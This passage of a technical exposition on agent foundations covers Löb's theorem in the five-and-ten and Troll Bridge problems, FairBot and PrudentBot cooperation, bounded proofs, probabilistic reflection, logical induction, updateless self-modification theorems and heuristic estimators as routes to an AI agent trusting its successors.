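4. By the chicken rule, the agent takes the $10 and gets 10, so ψ is false.

PA now proves □ψ → ¬ψ instead of □ψ → ψ, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. If PA is sound, it does not prove ψ, and the agent takes the $10.

If PA is sound, the agent never has to use the chicken rule, because a proof of A ≠ 10 would lead it to take the $10, making the proved sentence false. Casper (2020) explains in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that no such proof exists because the agent would defy it.

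### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble, and Demski describes it in the post *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Let χ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA proves □χ → χ as follows:

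1. Suppose PA proves χ, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Together with χ, this means PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA also proves that the agent does cross, because it can check the proof that made the agent cross.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves χ. If PA is consistent, it does not also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays put.

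Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, not to this decision. An agent that insists on proof can't show that the bridge is safe, because it can't prove that PA is consistent. His complaint is that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

A reader replied that the reasoning seems sane when reworded. An agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will blow up. Demski agreed that this was a fair account of the argument, but compared it to bad reasoning in chess. A player should first work out what a move leads to on the board. A player who instead assumes that only a madman would make the move, and that a madman would go on to lose, may reject a good move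 through circular reasoning.

A version with probabilities supports Demski's side better. This agent gives probability 0 to any statement its logic refutes, and it crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays put in a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule made the agent cross. Suppose again that the logic proves χ and the agent crosses. Crossing had an expected payoff of −10, so only the chicken rule can have made the agent cross, and the bridge blows up. So □χ implies χ, and Löb's theorem gives χ as before.

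This agent refuses to cross no matter how sure it is that its logic is consistent, even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. An agent that can weigh risks should cross, so the refusal is a real mistake even though the troll is contrived.

According to Demski, agents that use the chicken rule fail at Troll Bridge, but agents without it fall for spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. He allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard a problem, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it.

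Casper describes a way to block the argument, which assumes that the agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed must agree with whatever it can prove from the assumption that it crosses. If the estimate can differ from the proof, an agent that has proved χ may still expect to cross safely, and therefore cross, so the argument for □χ → χ fails. But the agent then needs a source of good estimates other than logic.

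Agents that learn by trial and error, without using logic, can cross the bridge if they initially expect crossing to go well. Demski claims, leaving out the proof, that an agent based on logical induction, a method for learning the probabilities of mathematical statements, may cross safely many times, then find the Löbian argument and stop crossing.

### FairBot

Löb's theorem, which produces an unwanted proof in the five-and-ten problem, can produce a useful one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

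If the players are programs that can read each other's code, a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But two such programs would defect against each other if their code differed even trivially. They can't solve this by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

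When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show. Let p be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and q be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves these lines:

1. □q → p (the first FairBot's code)
2. □p → q (the second FairBot's code)
3. □(p and q) → (□p and □q)
4. □(p and q) → (p and q) (lines 1 to 3)
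5. p and q (line 4, by Löb's theorem)

The proof doesn't require the programs to be identical, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use theories that contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent", because both theories include all the theorems of PA.

The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. A program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect would, by the same argument, defect against a copy of itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent likewise took the note that it could take only if it found a proof.

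Neither player can gain by replacing its FairBot with another program. A replacement that defects gets at most 1, because the remaining FairBot defects too, and one that cooperates gets at most 2. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this result again in an appendix. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives the same result for a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

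### PrudentBot and the calculation in provability logic

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates with an opponent exactly when both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

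Provability logic (GL) reduces such encounters to a simple calculation. It uses a chain of worlds of any length, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □A is true at world n when A is true at every lower-numbered world. For two FairBots, the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p, where p and q mean that the first and second FairBot cooperate. Every □A is true at world 0 because no world has a lower number, so p and q are both true there. They are therefore also true at world 1, and so on for every world. PA proves a sentence of this kind exactly when it is true at all worlds. If PA is sound, the programs actually do whatever holds at all worlds from some number on.

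The table shows what the first program named does to the second at each world (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| World | FairBot to FairBot | FairBot to DefectBot | PrudentBot to FairBot | PrudentBot to CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | C | C |
| 2 | C | D | C | D |
| 3 and above | C | D | C | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves the false sentence that DefectBot cooperates. This condition is equivalent to □⊥, which is true only at world 0. FairBot therefore defects, but PA cannot prove this because FairBot cooperates at world 0. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent rules out world 0, so the stronger theory proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot uses this stronger theory for its second condition because, with PA alone, FairBot would fail the condition and PrudentBot would defect against it.

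Once the second condition holds, PrudentBot and FairBot have the same equations as two FairBots, so they cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. Against CooperateBot, the second condition requires the enlarged theory to prove that CooperateBot defects, which it does only if it is inconsistent. The statement that it is inconsistent is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot defects.

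PrudentBot has to check how its opponent behaves towards a third program. Suppose an agent instead used only what PA proves about its opponent's behaviour towards the agent itself. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although doing so may seem unkind. They argue that many things fit CooperateBot's description, such as a cold virus that does not mutate into something worse, and that nobody feels obliged to spread the cold in return.

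No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues consider the programs whose choices GL can describe in this way. If two of them ever behave differently towards such a program, there is another program that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They do not conclude that rational agents in general will cooperate, because real agents rarely have reliable access to each other's code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long.

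### Limits on the length of proofs

The FairBots above can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Let FairBotₖ be a version that checks all proofs of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. For large enough k, two of these programs cooperate with each other, although it looks as if they would search up to the limit, find nothing and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and that none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

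Write □[n]φ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters". Critch's theorem concerns a formula p(k) and a computable function f that grows fast enough. If PA proves

for every k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than K. The proofs here may use binary numbers and abbreviations.

The growth condition is f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)). Here lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, roughly the number of characters needed to write k in binary, and O(lg k) stands for any quantity that stays below some fixed multiple of it. The function E bounds the length of proofs about proofs. If φ has a proof of n characters, PA can prove that fact in at most E(n) characters. The sign ≻ means that f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of the right-hand side. Critch expects E(n) to be at most a fixed multiple of n in practical systems. In that case f only has to outgrow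 every multiple of lg k, as f(k) = k easily does.

The proof follows Löb's, with a count of characters added. It uses a function g that grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that f grows faster than E(g(k)).

1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula L(k) for which PA proves, for every k, L(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] L(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. PA can prove this fact in at most E(g(k)) characters.
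3. Combining these two proofs with line 1 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k) + E(g(k)) + O(lg k), where the last term covers the cost of applying line 1 to the number k. For large k, this is less than f(k).
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) follows. So for all large k, □[g(k)] L(k) → p(k).
5. By line 1, L(k) holds for all large k. This general statement has one proof of fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only O(lg k) characters. So for large k, L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
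6. By lines 4 and 5, p(k) holds for all large k.

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". The program's code implies □[k] p(k) → p(k), so the theorem applies with f(k) = k, and the two FairBots cooperate whenever k is above some threshold.

Critch extends this result to programs with different designs and different limits. Each program must cooperate whenever its opponent's cooperation can be proved within its own basic limit plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's code. If the allowance is large enough, any two such programs cooperate once both their basic limits are also large enough. When E(n) is at most a fixed multiple of n, an allowance of seven times the square of the opponent's code length is enough.

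The limit is on the length of proofs, not the time spent searching for them. The number of possible texts of k characters grows exponentially with k, so a program that tried them all would be too slow to be useful. Critch doesn't calculate how large k has to be.

The bounded theorem also shows that the five-and-ten problem remains when proof search is limited. Let p(k) be ψ for an agent that searches proofs of up to k characters. As before, □[k] p(k) → p(k) holds, so ψ is true of every such agent with a large enough limit. Since ψ is false of any agent that takes the $10, all of these agents take the $5.

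### How long a proof of consistency has to be

Limits on proof length also change what an agent can prove about its own consistency. PA cannot prove that it is consistent (¬□⊥), but for each number n it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters (¬□[n]⊥). The obvious method is to check every text of up to n characters, which takes a number of steps exponential in n.

Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that PA has much shorter proofs of ¬□[n]⊥, with length polynomial in n. They use a partial truth predicate that covers only formulas of at most n characters. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also found a lower bound. For some fixed ε > 0, the shortest proof of ¬□[n]⊥ has at least n^ε characters when n is large. This is a finite counterpart of Gödel's second theorem. If PA could prove its consistency for all n at once, it could prove each case in O(lg n) characters, which would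 contradict the lower bound.

In the two-register example, suppose the helper considers only proofs of up to n characters. A proof that a wrong pair is correct would lead to a slightly longer proof of a contradiction. The first agent can rule this out with a proof whose length is polynomial in n, so it can approve a helper that uses the same theory, and it doesn't have to repeat the helper's whole search. But if the first agent also has a length limit, the approval has to fit within that limit. The bounds of Friedman and Pudlák do not settle whether an agent with limit n could approve a copy of itself with the same limit.

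Mutual cooperation has a much shorter proof. Two FairBots with limit k need only O(lg k) characters to prove that they will cooperate, because one general proof covers all large k. An agent that adds the axiom "PA is consistent" can prove ¬□[n]⊥ just as briefly, but it still needs long proofs of the corresponding statement about its own enlarged theory.

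## Self-trust with probabilities in place of proofs

A proof-based agent can rely on its helper only if it proves □φ → φ. With the payoffs at the two registers, an agent that weighs probabilities can rely on its helper if it is a little over 98 per cent sure that whatever the helper writes will be correct. Löb's theorem does not stop an agent from being that sure. But new facts can lower probabilities, whereas deduction is monotonic, so delegation carries a risk that it did not carry for the proof-based agent.

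### A coin that only the proposer has seen

The 2013 draft uses a coin to show the risk. Suppose an agent accepts any action that it expects to pay more than $20. One action pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if tails. An agent that has not seen the coin expects $30, so it accepts. Now suppose that a second program, which has seen the coin, proposes this action to the agent only when the coin has landed tails. The agent then gets $10 every time it accepts.

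The agent's estimate of $30 was correct until the proposal arrived. What it needed was the expected payoff given that this program makes the proposal, which is $10. For a claim φ in general, it needs something like

P(φ, given that the helper's probability for φ is at least p) ≥ p.

This principle is the probabilistic counterpart of □φ → φ, and it can't hold for every φ either. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ that is provably equivalent to "the helper's probability for χ is below 0.5". If the helper's probability is 0.5 or more, χ is false, so the left side is 0 when p is 0.5. Probabilities avoid Löb's theorem, but an agent that uses them still needs a principle of trust that allows for sentences like χ.

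### Probabilistic reflection

The proof of Alfred Tarski's 1930s theorem on truth uses the same kind of sentence, one equivalent to its own falsehood. The theorem states that no consistent theory containing PA has a formula True(x) for which the theory proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every sentence φ of its language.

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz found that a language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences almost perfectly, although it can't describe their truth. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced the work as a new approach to the problem of AIs that build successors.

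Let P(φ) be the probability of φ, and let the language have a symbol Pr with which its sentences can refer to these probabilities. P must be coherent, which means that it gives theorems probability 1 and contradictions 0, and that P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and ¬ψ). The reflection principle is a schema, with one case for each sentence φ and each pair of fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

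Consider a sentence S that is equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is below 0.3", or Pr(S) < 0.3.

1. Suppose P(S) is below 0.3. By the schema, P is certain that Pr(S) < 0.3. This is S itself, so P(S) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(S) is above 0.3. Then P is certain that Pr(S) > 0.3, which makes S false, so P(S) = 0, again a contradiction.
3. So P(S) is exactly 0.3.

The schema's strict inequalities make this last value possible. If the schema allowed a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, we could set a and b both to 0.3. P would then assign probability 1 to Pr(S) being exactly 0.3, which would make S false, so P(S) would have to be 0 instead of 0.3. With strict inequalities, P assigns probability 1 only to Pr(S) lying within intervals around 0.3, such as between 0.299 and 0.301. It assigns probability 0.3 to Pr(S) being slightly below 0.3. The gap would have to be smaller than 1/n for every ordinary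 number n, so it can exist only in models with nonstandard numbers.

To show that a suitable P exists, Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a rule must send some object to itself. For any coherent P, let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that describe P correctly, in the sense that they are certain of a < Pr(φ) < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. The aim is to find a P that belongs to F(P). An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem provides one if three facts hold:

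- F(P) is never empty. Any model of the base theory becomes an example when we let Pr stand for P.
- A mixture of two assignments in F(P) is also in F(P), since if both are certain of something, so is the mixture.
- Membership survives limits. If P₁, P₂, P₃, … approach P, and P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on so does every Pₙ(φ).

The third fact would fail without strict inequalities, because a sequence can approach an endpoint from outside the interval.

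The proof gives no method for calculating P, and no such method can exist. P assigns probability 1 to theorems of PA and 0 to refutable sentences, so a program that could calculate P even roughly would separate the two groups, which no program can do. P also assigns probability 0.3 to its own reflection principle failing for S. P gives S probability 0.3. If S holds, then Pr(S) < 0.3, and the principle would require Pr to give the sentence "Pr(S) < 0.3" probability 1. But P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr gives this sentence a probability close to 0.3.

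The principle also leaves open the probability of sentences of the form "this sentence is probably true", which *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* examines. Let H be equivalent to Pr(H) > 0.3. The reasoning used for S shows that H must have probability 0, 0.3 or 1, but not which. In PA, by contrast, Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is a theorem.

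P also has no rule for acting, so it is not an agent. Agents that use P to trust their successors face the procrastination paradox.

### Logical induction

An agent that runs on a computer needs probabilities that a program can calculate and improve with more time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes such a program. Each day a slow deductive process lists more theorems, and the program assigns probabilities to sentences that the process may not prove or disprove for a long time, if ever.

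"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. Traders can buy or sell at that price, but the amounts they trade must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader's holdings on day n have one value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it risks at most a fixed sum and can make unlimited money. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets it.

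If shares in φ and ¬φ each cost 45 cents, for example, a trader can buy one of each for 90 cents and be sure of receiving $1. A market that kept allowing this would be exploitable. Similarly, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 20 cents for large n. A trader that sells these shares pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 10 cents a share on average, and it can limit its risk by keeping its early bets small. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents unless some efficient program can predict the digits.

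The program combines more and more traders into one and each day looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the traders respond continuously to prices, so as a price rises, they reach a point where they neither buy nor sell.

#### What an inductor believes about PA

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by the second incompleteness theorem, but a logical inductor that receives only PA's theorems still comes to trust PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of length f(n) or less derives a contradiction from PA approaches 1 as n increases. The same is true of ZFC, a stronger theory, if ZFC is consistent. The inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories, often long before anyone could find the contradiction.

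A logical inductor never becomes sure that PA is consistent in general. That sentence and its negation are both compatible with PA, so its probability approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Logical inductors also don't meet a requirement in the 2013 draft, that an agent that believes φ(n) for each n also believes it for all n. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can satisfy a closely related requirement together with coherence in the limit.

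The finite version is enough to approve a helper at the registers that searches through proofs up to a fixed length. But that helper uses PA, and the harder case is trusting another reasoner that uses probabilities.

### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor can price sentences about its own prices. Let Sₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 0.3". As n increases, the price of Sₙ on day n approaches 0.3. If the price were clearly lower, Sₙ would be true and traders would buy, since each share would pay $1. If it were clearly higher, Sₙ would be false and they would sell. The price ends up so close to 0.3 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

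As n grows, the probability the inductor assigns to φₙ today also approaches the probability it expects to assign to φₙ on a later day. For example, it will not keep assigning 40% to a type of sentence while expecting to assign 70% tomorrow.

The self-trust theorem goes further and concerns what the inductor believes now about the cases where its later self becomes confident. It involves these quantities:

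- φₙ is a sentence that a program can write down in time polynomial in n.
- f(n) is a day later than n, which a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n).
- qₙ is the price of φₙ on day f(n).
- pₙ is a threshold between 0 and 1, which may depend on the prices up to day n in an efficiently computable, continuous way.
- wₙ is a weight. It is 0 if qₙ is at most pₙ, rises in a straight line above pₙ, and reaches 1 at pₙ + δₙ, where δₙ is a small positive fraction that a program can calculate efficiently.

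Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and let [φₙ] be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

Eₙ([φₙ] · wₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(wₙ),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to 0 as n increases. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(wₙ) gives roughly this: if the inductor supposes that its later price for φ will exceed p, its present probability for φ on that supposition is at least p.

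The gradual weight handles the paradoxical cases. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, and the inductor learns this implication. The theorem with a sharp cut-off at 0.5 would therefore be false. With the gradual weight, the theorem lets the inductor expect to do better than its later self on such a sentence while trusting that self elsewhere.

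Suppose the machine with the registers sets a new problem every day, and the agent plans to answer problem n on day f(n), but only if its price for "this answer is correct" is above 0.99 that day. By the theorem, when n is large the agent can already expect an average of at least 20 × 0.99 − 1000 × 0.01 = $9.80 from the cases where it answers. It can therefore approve its later self's decisions to answer, which a proof-based agent could not do.

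The qualification "when n is large" is serious because the theorem is about a limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on how quickly inductors approach it are poor. On any particular day, the inductor may have no grounds for trusting its later self. The theorem also becomes uninformative when Eₙ(wₙ) is very small, meaning that the inductor assigns a low probability to its later self being confident, because even a small error is then relatively large. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not decide which questions to think about. It also has no rule for choosing actions, so the plan for the registers had to come from outside.

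### From beliefs to choices

It seems natural to add a rule that picks the action with the highest expected payoff according to the inductor. *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* and *Probabilistic Tiling*, both from 2018, try to make agents of this general kind tile. A basic difficulty is that the agent has to compare the action it takes with actions it doesn't take.

In the five-and-ten problem, the expected payoff from taking the $10 depends on a ratio whose denominator is the probability that the agent takes the $10. If the agent always takes the $5, the numerator and denominator both approach 0. The ratio can then settle at any value, even a payoff of $0, because bets about what happens if the agent takes the $10 never pay out. Occasional random actions would correct the mistake, but they are expensive when a wrong pair costs $1000, and they may be unacceptable when the action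 is to replace the agent itself.

### Updateless agents that leave themselves alone

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of choices and leave the source of the probabilities for later. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times.

An agent that updates on what it sees can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an updating agent refuses. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (100 − 10)/2 = $45, so the same agent would rewrite itself to pay if it could.

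Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. After observing o, the agent chooses the response to o that is best according to its original probabilities. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the responses to all observations at once. An agent using UDT 1.1 has no reason to modify itself as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, but the proof is almost trivial because the agent has no separate later decision to trust. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, so the agent has to reason about choices it has not yet made.

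The agent can also fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice. Its memory is erased between presses, but it is told which press is the second. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other press will be green with probability q, pressing green has an expected value of 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below 1/3. Yet an agent with such beliefs would choose to rewrite itself so that its other press is green.

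The main theorem rules out cases of this kind by assumption. Let m be an action, available at observation o, that rewrites the agent so that it does b on seeing another observation o′. The assumptions are:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** each such action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** doing m is worth the same as only pretending to do m, given that the agent does b at o′ anyway.
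- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** let V be the value of the best pair of actions for o and o′. If the agent supposes only that at o′ it will take whichever action belongs to the best pair, it expects at least V from its best response at o.
- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the action that looks best at o′ by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows the rule of UDT 1.0.

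The theorem states that UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Here is the proof, with E for expected utility and "best a" ranging over actions at o that do not modify the agent:

1. E(m at o) = E(pretend m at o, b at o′) (Fine-Grained Fairness)
2. This is at most V (V is the value of the best pair)
3. V is at most E(best a at o, "the action from the best pair" at o′) (Faith in Joint Argmax)
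4. That equals E(best a at o, "the action UDT 1.0 picks" at o′) (Action Coordination)
5. That equals E(best a at o) (Knowledge of Decision Procedure)

In lines 3 and 4, the agent knows only a description of its later action and may not know which action fits it, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally. The agent with the two buttons violates Action Coordination because red looks best by itself but green belongs to the best pair.

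Demski and colleagues see Faith in Joint Argmax as one of the proof's main weaknesses. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent that can't predict a smarter successor's actions will seldom know their value this exactly. The theorem also shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so in a tie.

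#### Where the probabilities could come from

The proof uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, so a logical inductor would be a natural source for them. But UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An updateless agent that used one would therefore be bound by beliefs it formed before doing any thinking.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of the coin game to show how they would like such an agent to behave. The coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor bases its payment on what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. An updateless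 agent would then learn from evidence unless it has a reason not to, and Demski and colleagues hope to extend this to the results of the agent's own thinking.

It is not clear what would count as an observation when a logical inductor changes its prices by thinking. A day of thinking gives it a new list of prices, and a sentence that writes out the full list is far longer than any it has priced that day. Sam Eisenstat proposed adding prices for these long sentences, chosen so that today's price for φ is the average of the prices φ has in tomorrow's possible lists. The inductor can then treat each new list as an observation. But this condition also allows it to be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's, which is usually false. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues do not consider it very good, and it produced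 no tiling theorem.

### Learning to have faith in one's later choices

A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the agent's expectation in line 3 fall short of V by up to ε. The other lines do not magnify the error, so the agent prefers a self-modifying action to its best alternative by at most ε. For example, if utilities run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, no self-modification can look more than 0.05 better than leaving the agent unchanged.

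The note then lets the agent learn, using a design by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer (2023) in which hypotheses recommend actions and promise payoffs, and the agent tests whether it receives those payoffs. In each round the agent picks a pair of actions, one for o and one for o′, and its error is the difference between V and the pair's actual value. If the agent's estimates track the rewards it receives, the average error over all rounds approaches 0. Similar arguments cover errors in the last two steps of the proof, so the average preference for self-modification also approaches 0.

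An agent's average error can approach 0 even if it never stops making mistakes. Suppose it wrongly prefers a rewrite by a full point in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and makes no error in the others. After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 mistakes, so its average error is 0.01, and the average keeps falling. But if it acts on one of these preferences and the rewrite is permanent, it can't correct the mistake later. Demski and colleagues had already suspected that realistic theorems would need some limit on self-modification, because an agent can't learn whether a permanent change was good by observing it for a finite time.

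The result has other limitations. One version requires that the agent's choice at o carry no information about its choice at o′. Another drops this condition but requires the agent to try every pair of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The agent need not carry out any rewrite to do this, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets it pretend to and take the forced action itself. The note also assumes coherence conditions on the inductor that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. It therefore replaces perfect foresight with demanding assumptions about learning, and whether a useful agent can meet them all is still an open question.

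### When one inductor should trust another

In the follow-up note, the agent and its modified version share a single list of prices. A successor with its own inductor would have a second list, and the note leaves that case open. The self-trust theorem doesn't cover that case either, because it is about an inductor's own later prices. In *Seeking Collaborators*, the general question for work on tiling is when one intelligence can trust another.

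The easy case is when a program can calculate the second inductor's prices for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader in the first market can then use those prices to bet. If they were predictably better than the first market's own prices, this trader would make unlimited money, which the criterion forbids. The first inductor therefore learns whatever it can from the second's prices. But an agent that could calculate its successor's opinions this easily would gain little from building the successor. When the successor thinks for longer than any efficient trader can, the first inductor has to judge it from its design or its record, and a good record on easy questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on hard ones. As in the coin example, a successor with accurate opinions can also hurt the first agent through its choice of which opinions to act on.

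The follow-up note suggests that the predecessor might pass on a description of the questions that matter for its decisions and require the successor's probabilities for them to be well calibrated. The predecessor would not have to predict the successor's actions. No theorem yet shows that this would be enough.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano returned to the subject in 2022 with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They asked for an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments and returns a best guess at its value. Such arguments often treat things as independent until someone points out a connection.

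Each new argument can overturn the previous estimate. For example, suppose we want to estimate how many of the thousand numbers after a million are the smaller of two primes that differ by 2. Near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, the answer would be about 1000/13.8², or 5. But n and n + 2 are both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 10. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 8.

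The 2022 work raised the possibility that heuristic estimators could escape limits like Löb's. One reason for hope is that self-trust asks less of an estimator than of a prover. A proof-based agent has to rule out every error in its own reasoning. An estimator only has to avoid errors that it could have predicted. If G(Y | π) is its estimate of Y given the arguments π, the basic requirement is

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0,

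so that, given the same arguments, it expects its error to be 0 on average. This resembles a logical inductor's expectation that its prices won't change predictably, but applies to a fixed set of arguments and not only in the limit.

Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two co-authors developed this idea in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). They argued for two stronger versions of the requirement but found it hard to tell whether a given estimator meets them. They then tried a simpler test, that an estimator's errors should average 0 over a range of problems, but ran into obstacles even for two specific problems. It is still a conjecture that such estimators avoid Löb's limits, because there is no general estimator that behaves as they want.

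## Where the model misrepresents learning agents

An agent that uses probabilities no longer needs a proof before it acts, but the proof-based model makes other assumptions that rarely hold for AI systems that learn. It assumes that the agent's beliefs follow from a list of axioms, that its successor's code is easy to interpret, and that a formula defines the agent's goal. The Löbian obstacle requires only some of the model's assumptions: a theory that contains PA, a rule that permits only actions the theory proves good, and a successor that acts on unforeseen proofs in the same theory. Dropping any of the others may make the model more realistic, but the agent still can't approve a copy of itself.

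### Axioms and trained weights

A designer can read the axioms of an agent modeled with Peano arithmetic and work out what follows from them. A neural network has weights instead of axioms. These are numbers, often billions of them, that a training program adjusts in small steps to improve the network's outputs. People find out what a network "believes" mainly by asking it questions, and its answers may change with the wording.

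Since a network is a program, PA can still express the statement Yφ, "the network answers yes when asked whether φ". Provability satisfies the derivability conditions D1 and D2, but Y generally doesn't. A network may answer no to a theorem, contrary to D1, or answer yes to φ → ψ and φ but no to ψ, contrary to D2. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't limit what the network can accept about its own answers.

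The proof-based agent doesn't know every theorem at once either, since it has to search for proofs, but given enough time it can prove anything that follows from its axioms. The Löbian obstacle depends on this ability, but an agent that avoids the obstacle by failing to draw conclusions has gained no reason to trust its successor. If a network answers yes to "Will a copy of you write only correct pairs?", that answer is only as reliable as the network is accurate on such questions.

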